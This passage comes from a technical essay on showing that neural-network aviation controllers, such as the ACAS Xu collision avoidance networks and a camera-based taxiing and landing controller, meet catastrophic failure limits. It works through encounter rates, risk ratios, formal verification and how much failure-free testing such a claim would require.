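Other researchers try to prove that no image can lead to a failure, instead of estimating probabilities. Since nobody can write down a formula for everything a camera might see, they replace the camera with a second network that generates an image for each position of the aeroplane. They have tested this method on a small version of TaxiNet since 2022. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes a problem based on the combined image generator and controller. The task is to check whether the output stays close to a simpler approximation, which covers single outputs but not a whole taxi run.

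*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a more accurate image generator whose settings correspond to physical conditions such as lighting. For taxiing, its images scored up to 0.904 on a standard measure of similarity to unseen simulated camera frames, compared with 0.855 for the best earlier generator. Identical images would score 1.

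They then tested their proof method on a car that must brake before an obstacle, using an earlier greyscale image generator. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 of them safe and found at least one unsafe run in each of the others. The previous best method left 3,868 cells undecided.

Such a proof holds even when errors persist, because it allows the conditions to change in any way, or stay the same, from one step to the next. Within the model, the probability of failure from a proven cell is zero. But Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera.

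The taxiing problem lasts 16 seconds and the controller updates the steering once a second, so one run uses about 16 images. Suppose a developer had proved the system safe for every image the generator can produce. By the union bound, the real aeroplane would meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per run if each camera image had at most about a 6 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of being outside the generator's range. If such images tend to occur together, this limit could be up to 16 times higher.

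## ACAS Xu collision avoidance and failure per encounter

A taxiing network steers on every flight, but a collision avoidance system needs to act only when another aircraft comes close. Its safety depends on how it responds to these encounters and on whether it avoids issuing advisories the rest of the time. Converting a target per flight hour into a target per encounter therefore requires the number of encounters per flight hour, which depends on the airspace and is outside the developer's control.

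### A table of advisories compressed into networks

Airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since the 1990s. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the hand-written rules in TCAS were so intertwined that designers struggled to predict the effect of even small changes. The FAA therefore began supporting a successor, ACAS X, in the early 2010s. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft, and ACAS Xr for helicopters and similar aircraft.

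ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a table of scores that designers compute in advance. The computation works backwards in time from a possible collision. For each situation and possible advisory, it averages the penalties over what the two aircraft might do next. The penalty is large for a collision and smaller for alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier advisory. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

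ACAS Xu's horizontal table has five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right. It covers 120 million combinations of distance, angles, speeds, time until vertical separation is lost, and previous advisory. The table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for existing certified avionics, so from 2016 Kyle Julian and others trained neural networks to reproduce it. The final version, described in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), consists of 45 small networks that together need about a thousandth of the storage. The system issues an advisory once a second, so a one-minute encounter contains about 60 decisions.

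Julian and colleagues' first network chose a different advisory from the table at 2 percent of the table's points. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, however, its probability of a near collision was 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, lower than the table's 1.55 × 10⁻⁴. They suggest that this is because the network interpolates more smoothly between the table's points. The disagreement rate per decision was thus a poor guide to the failure rate per encounter.

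The next test compared the 45 networks with a revised table in 10 million simulated encounters. The first set of networks had a near-collision probability of 1.85 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. Better training lowered the networks' probability to 1.45 × 10⁻⁴. If every simulated encounter counts equally, the final networks had about 21 fewer near collisions than the table's roughly 1,470, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

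### Near mid-air collisions and failures per demand

These simulations count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are simultaneously less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. This definition lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues put the probability that an NMAC is an actual collision at less than 0.1. The distances suit crewed aircraft. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues derive a smaller volume for small drones in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*.

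Let

- *E* be the number of encounters per flight hour
- *P* be the probability of a near collision per encounter
- *C* be the probability that a near collision is a collision.

Then

collisions per flight hour = *E* × *P* × *C*.

The failure probability per demand is the probability that protective equipment fails when it is needed. For collision avoidance, a demand could be any encounter, or only an encounter that would become a near collision if nobody intervened. Either definition works if the demand rate and the failure probability both use it. In the American data described below, about one encounter in 330 would become a near collision without TCAS, so mixing the definitions would make the answer wrong by a factor of about 330.

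### Encounter models from radar data

An encounter model generates random encounters that resemble those in real airspace, and so supplies the operational profile for testing. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2008) built one for encounters in which air traffic control would probably intervene. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) says the model's data came from nine months of radar recordings across the United States, covering 24 million flight hours. A filter picked out 393,077 encounters that TCAS should be able to resolve, or 0.0163 per flight hour.

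The model contains a joint probability distribution for the aircraft's starting conditions, which preserves relationships such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. It also contains the probabilities that each aircraft's motion will change from one time step to the next. To create an encounter, a program draws the starting conditions and moves both aircraft forward step by step.

An earlier European model had 0.0023 encounters per flight hour, a seventh of the American rate. Espindle and colleagues think this is probably because American airspace has denser traffic and more aircraft flying by sight. The published rates count each encounter once, although it involves two aircraft, so an individual aircraft in the American data had an encounter about every 31 hours rather than every 61.

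Unmanned aircraft also meet light aircraft that are not in contact with a controller. *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System Version 2.0* (Weinert, Harkleroad et al., 2013) provides a model of these encounters that samples the two flight paths independently. Designers may have too little radar data for new types of aircraft, and then have to rely on expert judgement.

A large number of simulated encounters can overstate how much is known. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes tests of ACAS Xa in 9 million simulated encounters. The model that generated them drew on 12 million flight hours of radar data, but only 22,876 recorded encounters were close enough to contribute. If radar never recorded a certain kind of encounter, the model may not produce it, however many encounters it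 generates. The simulations also mainly tested the decision logic. Engineers checked the tracking software on only tens of thousands of flight hours, and EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring the system throughout its life.

### The risk ratio

Standards usually judge a collision avoidance system by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = *P* with the system / *P* without it.

A system with a risk ratio of 5 percent leaves 5 near collisions for every 100 that would occur without it. The encounter rate cancels out of the ratio because it is the same with and without the system. The probability that a near collision is an actual collision also cancels out if the system does not change how close the near collisions are. Testers can also run the same encounters through two systems, which makes it easier to tell a real difference from chance.

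| System and situation | Origin of encounters | Encounters simulated | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS 7.1 on both aircraft, both pilots respond | United States | 500,000 | 1.59% |
| TCAS 7.1 on both aircraft, one pilot ignores it | United States | 500,000 | 9.61% |
| TCAS 7.1 on one aircraft only | United States | 500,000 | 12.29% |
| TCAS 7.1, other aircraft with or without a system | Europe | 9 million | About 4.9% |
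| ACAS Xa, other aircraft with or without a system | Europe | 9 million | 3.7–4.2% |

Julian and colleagues compare the networks with the table but not with an aircraft that has no collision avoidance system, so their results do not give a risk ratio. On the untested assumption that their encounters were as dangerous as the American ones, which had a near-collision probability of 0.003 without a system, the final networks would have a risk ratio of about 5 percent.

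The risk ratio depends on the encounters as well as the system. With TCAS 7.1 on both aircraft and both pilots responding, EUROCONTROL found a risk ratio below 0.2 percent, about an eighth of the American figure for the same version. The two studies used different encounters and may also have treated altimeter errors differently.

A low risk ratio can also accompany a high accident rate. In the earlier European model, TCAS on both aircraft had a risk ratio of 2.0 percent, slightly higher than in the American model. The American airspace would still have about six times as many near collisions per flight hour, because it has so many more encounters per hour. The risk ratio is good for choosing between two systems, but a target per flight hour also requires the encounter rate.

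### Converting 10⁻⁹ per hour into a limit per encounter

Suppose that an unmanned aircraft uses the neural version of ACAS Xu, and that collisions the network fails to prevent must stay below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The American encounter rate of 0.0163 is a measured value. Three other inputs are assumptions: that this rate applies to the unmanned aircraft, that one near collision in ten is a collision, and that the network may use the whole target. Then

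*P* = 10⁻⁹ / (0.0163 × 0.1) ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁷,

or one near collision in about 1.6 million encounters. With a probability of 0.003 when there is no system, the risk ratio could be at most 0.02 percent. The best American result for TCAS is about 80 times higher.

The union bound over 60 decisions gives a limit of 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ per decision. If every decision in a flight hour could cause a collision, the limit for a system that decides once a second would be 10⁻⁹ / 3,600, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹³. Counting only decisions made during encounters, and allowing a factor of ten for near collisions that are not collisions, relaxes the limit by a factor of about 37,000.

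Any error in the encounter rate carries straight through to the limit:

| Encounters per flight hour | Basis | Limit on near collisions per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00163 | A tenth of the American rate | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.0023 | Earlier European rate | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.0163 | American rate | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.033 | American rate per individual aircraft | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.163 | Ten times the American rate | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

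If the developer designs for 0.0163 and the aircraft flies where encounters are ten times as frequent, the collision rate rises to 10⁻⁸ per hour even though the network has not changed. An error in the encounter rate changes the collision rate proportionally, whereas the Gaussian assumption reduced the effect of a comparable error on protection levels in satellite navigation. A drone operator who moves from remote farmland to the outskirts of an airport would therefore need a new calculation.

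The inputs may also be too pessimistic. Without TCAS, the same American figures imply 0.0163 × 0.003 × 0.1 ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per flight hour, or one in about 200,000 hours. Katz and colleagues report an actual rate of about one in 4 million hours for American general aviation, which mostly lacks such systems, and one in 650 million for jet airliners worldwide. Part of the difference is probably because 0.1 is an upper limit and the simulated pilots react only to advisories, while real pilots also look out of the window.

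It is debatable whether the limit of 10⁻⁹ should apply to every collision that the system fails to prevent. Collision avoidance is a last layer of protection, after airspace design and the work of controllers and pilots. If those layers fail and TCAS then fails too, the aircraft is no worse off than it would be without TCAS. The case for an absolute limit is much stronger when the system causes the collision.

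### Near collisions that the system causes

Safety studies divide the remaining near collisions into two groups. Unresolved near collisions would have happened without the system, and it failed to prevent them. Induced near collisions happen only because of the system, for example when an advisory tells an aircraft to descend just as it is about to pass safely above another.

Let *f* be the share of encounters that would become near collisions without the system, *u* the probability that the system fails to resolve one of these, and *i* the probability that it turns a harmless encounter into a near collision. Then

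*P* = *f* × *u* + (1 − *f*) × *i*.

For TCAS 7.1 on both aircraft with both pilots responding, the figures of Espindle and colleagues give *f* = 0.0031, *u* = 0.0128 and *i* ≈ 10⁻⁵. The system causes a near collision in only about one harmless encounter in 100,000, and a test confined to dangerous encounters would miss all of these induced near collisions. But harmless encounters outnumber dangerous ones by about 320 to 1, so induced near collisions make up a fifth of all near collisions. The share rises to 44 percent when one pilot ignores the advisories.

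At 0.0163 encounters per hour, the system induces 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ near collisions per flight hour. If one in ten of these were a collision, the rate would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is 16 times the catastrophic limit. The system is still well worth having because it prevents about 320 near collisions for each one it causes. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) treats some induced near collisions as normal but warns that too many could mean the logic creates a hazard under specific conditions.

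Regulators have nevertheless used an absolute limit for at least one known flaw. TCAS version 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse an advisory after the other aircraft had manoeuvred against it. This contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. According to EUROCONTROL, the risk from the flaw exceeded the tolerable European rate for catastrophic events caused by equipment, and version 7.1 corrected the flaw.

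The number of harmless encounters to include depends on which maneuvers the system can order. To measure the collision risk with ACAS Xa, EUROCONTROL simulated only encounters in which the aircraft would pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally, at a range of vertical distances. It used wider passes, up to 5 nautical miles, to study how often the system issues alerts. The 500-foot limit saves computing time and is reasonable for ACAS Xa, because climbing or descending hardly changes the horizontal distance. But ACAS Xu also orders turns, which can bring together two aircraft that would have passed miles apart, so its risk estimates have to include those wider passes.

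*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a near collision involving an early set of networks. A slow aircraft flies at about 68 knots while one nearly ten times as fast approaches from behind at the same altitude. The slow aircraft has already cleared the other's path, but when the two are about nine nautical miles apart, the network outputs a weak right turn that eventually takes the slow aircraft back into it.

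Suppose that an unmanned aircraft has ten such distant passes per flight hour, and that its network causes a near collision in one out of ten million. If one near collision in ten is a collision, the rate is

10 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour,

which is 100 times the target. The network could have a perfect record in the 0.0163 close encounters per hour and still fail because of passes that the encounter model left out. The failure probability per distant pass would have to be at most 10⁻⁹.

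### Proofs about single advisories and whole encounters

The ACAS Xu networks were among the first test cases for neural network verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's output for every input in a given range. Simulation can check millions of situations but always leaves gaps between them. Julian and colleagues suggest using a tool called Reluplex to prove that a network will always issue an alert when an intruder is nearby. Reluplex searches for an input that violates this property, and if it shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the range.

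Such a proof concerns one decision and does not establish whether the alert came early enough, whether the next advisory will contradict it, how quickly the remote pilot will respond, or how accurate the sensors are. A network could satisfy every proven property and still steer an aircraft into a near collision through a series of individually reasonable turns. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety guarantee must cover the aircraft's motion as well as the network. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that nobody had yet proved that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

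The 2022 counterexample rules out such a proof for at least one early set of networks, but it does not show how often the failure would occur. An aircraft at 68 knots will rarely meet one at 650 knots at the same altitude, and a failure confined to such meetings might add very little to the hourly rate. To find out, the developer would have to use an encounter model to estimate the total probability of the situations that lead to a near collision.

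*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) combines the two approaches for networks loosely based on the vertical logic of ACAS X. It uses verification to find which advisories a network could issue in each region of situations, then uses a probabilistic model of aircraft motion to bound the probability of a near collision. Like barrier functions, which bound the probability of failure over a whole episode, this method gives a bound for a whole encounter. The bound is only as reliable as the assumed motion of the other aircraft, and converting it to a rate per flight hour requires the encounter rate.

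### Approval of ACAS X and of its neural versions

Katz and colleagues report that, as of October 2025, ACAS Xa had a published industry standard and an FAA order setting out how manufacturers should build compliant equipment. EASA has also proposed letting aeroplanes in Europe carry it in place of TCAS 7.1. The standards prescribe the logic as computer code, which helps explain why a manufacturer cannot simply replace the table with a network that performs similarly.

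The collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 drew attention to ACAS Xr. TCAS performed as intended, but Katz and colleagues think the accident shows the need to extend collision avoidance to helicopters. In tests of ACAS Xr, NASA simulated about 7 million encounters between unmanned cargo aircraft and recorded traffic. The simulated pilots could take up to 19 seconds to begin responding, compared with 5 seconds in the TCAS studies. That delay takes up much of the final minute, so a risk ratio measured with the faster response would not apply.

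The neural versions remain research systems. In 2018, Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics unprecedented, and in 2025 Katz and colleagues still expected that certifying systems that use them would require new regulatory processes. They suggest that the approval of ACAS X could serve as a model, because regulators accepted an optimised table that nobody had written by hand. But an engineer can inspect every entry in the table because the number of entries is finite, whereas a network also has to behave safely at every point between them.

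## How many episodes a demonstration would need

Julian and colleagues could measure near-collision probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ because their networks failed more than a thousand times in 10 million simulated encounters. A controller that meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ will almost never fail during a test, so the tester has to infer from the absence of failures that it meets the limit. Two papers from 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing could support that inference for software.

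### The case against testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

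Developers could also try to save time by correcting each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

A developer who retrains a network after each failure has the same difficulty. Retraining may also change how the network behaves in situations it used to handle well, so the old network's failure-free runs are only indirect evidence about the new one.

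Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an assessor with no initial belief, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a probability of

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of running for another *t* hours. After a billion failure-free hours, the chance of surviving a billion more is only one half.

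The assessor could start with a stronger belief, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual evidence could justify it. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of missing its target. A mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

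Redundancy has a similar limit. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that vote once a second, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per vote. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli could only place that probability between zero and about 10⁻².

Testing cannot easily show which figure is right. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. If the versions failed independently, joint failures would be about 300 times less frequent. Yet a 100-year test would have only an 8 percent chance of including a joint failure.

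### The zero-failure bound

A simple formula gives the number of failure-free runs that a claim needs. If a controller fails with probability *p* on each of *N* independent runs, the probability of seeing no failure is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ exp(−*Np*).

If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of *N* independent runs without a failure falls below 5 percent when *Np* exceeds −ln 0.05, which is about 3. After *N* runs without a failure, the tester can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 3/*N*. This confidence means that a controller with a failure probability of 3/*N* or more would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing the test, not that this particular controller has a 95 percent probability of meeting the limit.

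For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the tester needs 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

A controller that only just meets its limit has a 5 percent chance of passing such a test, compared with 22 percent for one that fails half as often and 74 percent for one that fails a tenth as often. The tester could plan to allow one failure, but the test would then need about 4.7/*p* runs instead of 3/*p*.

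Looser limits are much easier to check. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing systems that do not depend on extremely reliable software, and cited British guidelines under which safety software in nuclear plants is never credited with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand. Demonstrating that limit for a landing controller would take 30,000 failure-free landings. A hundred aeroplanes, each making four landings a day, would complete them in 75 days. Pilots would be ready to intervene, and every necessary intervention would count as a failure. A monitor and a backup would have to provide the rest of the required safety.

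### Landings in flight and in simulation

With two-hour flights and the European conversion method, the landing controller in the running example has a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing. The zero-failure bound then requires 1.5 billion landings. The fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes described earlier makes about 30 million landings in its lifetime, so the test would take as many landings as 50 such fleets make in their lifetimes. A test aeroplane that landed ten times an hour, day and night, would need about 17,000 years.

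A simulator can skip all but the last 20 seconds of each flight. The 1.5 billion landings then take 8.3 million simulated hours, 1/360 of the 3 billion flight hours they represent. If each of 10,000 processors runs the simulation at 100 times real time, the test takes about 8 hours.

That speed is plausible for a controller that reads a few numbers, such as height and airspeed. A camera-based controller needs a realistic image for every decision, and if the simulator can only render these in real time, the test takes 100 times as long. The table compares the running example with two other cases. The collision avoidance limit is the one calculated from the American encounter rate, assuming each encounter lasts one minute.

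| Controller and limit | Simulated hours without failure | At 100 times real time on 10,000 processors | In real time on 10,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter | 82,000 | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| Landing, 2 × 10⁻⁹ (European method) | 8.3 million | 8 hours | 35 days |
| Landing, 10⁻⁹ (FAA's exception) | 17 million | 17 hours | 69 days |
| Whole flight, 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 125 days | 34 years |

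Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. They thought this result was of no use for flight control, because a flight control system has to process at least ten inputs a second. They added that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

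Neither objection applies fully to a landing controller. It makes 50 decisions a second, but the limit applies to the landing, which happens once per flight. The simulator can also check automatically whether the aeroplane stayed on the runway, so nobody has to judge each command. The required number of runs is therefore feasible for short episodes, even with camera images, and the main doubt is how well the simulated landings represent real ones.

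### Situations missing from the simulator

No simulator includes everything that can happen on a runway. It may leave out an insect on the camera lens, or fresh markings painted over old ones that still show through. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for this kind of gap, which is to assume that the system fails whenever reality violates an assumption of the model. Then

*P*(failure) ≤ *P*(failure in a situation the simulator covers) + *P*(situation the simulator omits).

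Suppose that one real landing in a million involves a fatal situation that the simulator omits. After 1.5 billion perfect simulated landings, the bound is

2 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁶ per landing,

which is 500 times the limit. Most of the computing made almost no difference to this total. The first three million landings, about a minute's work for the 10,000 fast processors, already bring the first term down to 10⁻⁶. The remaining eight hours can reduce the total only from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶.

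To meet the limit, the developer could allow 10⁻⁹ for each term. Showing by observation that omitted situations are this rare would take 3 billion real landings without one, which is as impractical as testing the controller in flight. A more realistic programme might compare a million real landings with the simulator and find no omitted situations. This would put an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per landing on their rate. Even if engineers could show that only one omitted situation in 1,000 is fatal, the contribution from omitted situations would be up to 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is still over the limit.

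### Errors in the operational profile

A simulator can also model a situation perfectly but generate it too rarely. The landing controller described earlier always fails when a low sun shines on a wet runway, which happens on one landing in a million. Suppose the simulator draws the weather and the sun's position separately, and so produces this combination only once in 10 billion landings. The combination then has an 86 percent chance of never appearing in 1.5 billion simulated landings. In that case, the controller would pass the test but fail in service 500 times as often as the limit allows.

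If the developer knew that no situation was more than *M* times as common in service as in the simulator, the failure probability in service would be at most *M* times the probability in the simulator. With *M* = 10, the test would need 15 billion landings, or about 83 hours on the fast processors. In the low-sun example, *M* is 10,000 and the test would take more than nine years.

*M* depends on the rarest situations, but a record of 100,000 real landings has less than a 10 percent chance of containing a one-in-a-million combination of conditions.

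### Why 1,000 decisions are not 1,000 tests

Each landing in the running example contains 1,000 decisions, so a developer might simulate only 1.5 million landings, count 1.5 billion decisions, and conclude that the test is large enough.

The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ applies to a whole landing, so the developer can't test individual decisions against it. At 1,000 decisions per landing, the union bound gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹² per decision. The zero-failure bound then requires 1.5 trillion decisions, which is still 1.5 billion landings. Counting decisions instead of landings therefore wouldn't reduce the testing required, even if the decisions were independent.

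In practice, decisions in the same landing tend to be right or wrong together. If they always are, 1.5 million landings count as only 1.5 million tests, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per landing, or 1,000 times the limit.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) treat each decision of a self-driving car's safety monitor as a separate test, but acknowledge that successive decisions may be linked and that independence is "only approximate, at best". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes a separate probability that a test fails when the previous one failed. In a model of this kind, if nine out of ten failures are immediately followed by another, *N* failure-free decisions show only that the share of wrong decisions is below about 30/*N*, ten times the usual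 bound.

Simulated landings can also be less independent than they look. If the 1.5 billion landings reuse wind recordings from 1,000 days, the test contains only 1,000 samples of the weather. Even if every landing succeeded, about three days in 1,000 could still have wind that the controller cannot handle. The developer can avoid this by generating new winds for every landing, but the claim then depends on the model that generates them.

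### Starting from a cautious prior belief

The zero-failure bound does not include what engineers know before the test. Bayesian methods can include this knowledge, but the result may depend heavily on details of the initial belief that nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with that statement.

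Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They supposed that an assessor is 90 percent confident, before any road tests, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The car would then need to drive 69 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million under the classical bound. If the assessor's initial confidence were 10 percent, the car would need 476 million.

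The same calculation works for the landing controller. Suppose that the assessor is 90 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹, a hundredth of the limit. In the least favourable case, it is exactly 2 × 10⁻¹¹ if the assessor is right and only just above 2 × 10⁻⁹ if the assessor is wrong. The initial odds are 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each failure-free landing raises the odds slightly, and after *N* landings they have grown by a factor of exp(*N* × 1.98 × 10⁻⁹). The number needed is therefore

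*N* = ln(19 / 9) / (1.98 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁸ landings.

| Initial confidence that the failure probability is at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Failure-free landings needed for 95 percent confidence in 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.6 billion |
| 50 percent | 1.5 billion |
| 90 percent | 380 million |
| 95 percent | None |

Strong prior evidence reduces the amount of testing needed by a factor of four, unless it is so strong that the assessor needs no test. Zhao and colleagues also point out that no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the level stated in the initial belief.

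Ninety percent confidence in 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for a neural network seems hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The prior belief would then mostly concern the monitor and the backup.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from the probability that the software has no dangerous faults. If that probability is 90 percent and a fleet completes a year without a failure, the chance that the same fleet completes another year without one is more than 95 percent, even in the worst case. They note that 90 percent confidence in the absence of catastrophic faults would by itself satisfy the aviation rule that a catastrophic failure is "not anticipated" during the life of the aircraft type. But they think this would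 be unacceptable if, in the other 10 percent of cases, the software might fail on one flight in 100.

This approach suits a short program that engineers can check completely better than it suits a trained network.

### The doubt that remains

A claim with 95 percent confidence leaves a 5 percent chance that the failure probability is higher than claimed, possibly much higher. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examined this problem for an expert who states a limit on a subsystem's failure probability and how confident they are in that limit. Suppose the landing controller has a 95 percent chance of meeting its limit and otherwise fails once in a million landings. Its average failure probability is then about 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 25 times the limit. To keep the average near the limit, the assessor would have to reduce the doubt from 5 percent to well below 1 percent, or show that even a controller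 that missed the limit would fail less often than once in a million landings.

Zhao and colleagues also give a formula for a car that has driven safely in one city and is about to enter another. We can treat the simulator as the first city and real runways as the second. Suppose the assessor begins with the 90 percent confidence used above and sees 1.5 billion simulated landings without a failure. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the controller fails no more often in reality than in the simulator, the formula requires no real landings to reach 95 percent confidence. If the assessor is only 90 percent sure, it requires about 480 million real landings without a failure.

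More simulation would not remove that requirement. Zhao and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, a longer perfect record in the first city increases the testing needed in the second, because it suggests that the first city was easier.

A single failure can reduce confidence in the claim even further. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They assume that the assessor has set a minimum for the total failure probability but not for each type of failure. If a failure occurs and the assessor knows its type, the worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. This is because the assessor's initial belief allows that a monitor meeting its target may never fail in that way, in which case the failure proves that the monitor misses its target.

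If the log records that a failure occurred but not its type, the same assessor can regain confidence after a finite number of successes. Less detailed data therefore support a more optimistic claim. A developer of a landing controller should record how each simulated failure happened and argue in advance that every type of failure has some minimum probability.

### Methods that need fewer runs

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it over-represents dangerous conditions and then corrects for this, as in the earlier crosswind example. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) applies it to estimating failure probabilities.

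Another method, subset simulation, estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. For a landing, it might estimate how often the aeroplane strays 3 metres from the centreline, then how often a landing that strays 3 metres goes on to reach 5, and so on to the edge of the runway. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of failure. *SCARCE* (2026), which deals with vision and language models, compares subset simulation with plain sampling for a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling needs about 10 million runs to estimate it to within 10 percent, while subset simulation needs about 100,000.

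That probability is still 5,000 times the landing limit. Reaching 2 × 10⁻⁹ would take about nine stages and 180,000 runs if each stage had a probability of one in ten and used 20,000 runs, as in this comparison. For neural controllers, the proofs by Badings and colleagues reached 10⁻⁶ on small problems without relying on sampling.

Subset simulation needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. *SCARCE* points out that designing such a measure requires detailed knowledge of how the system fails, and proposes learning the measure from data instead. Distance from the centreline would be a poor measure for the controller that fails in low sun. It may land perfectly until the exact combination of sun and wet runway occurs, so no earlier stage would lead the search towards that combination.

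Methods that concentrate on the failures they have already found can also miss others. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested several methods on a problem with three separate failure regions. One method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The error was visible because the test included a reference result from 100 million plain samples. A developer who used such a method to avoid billions of plain runs would have no reference result to check the estimate against.
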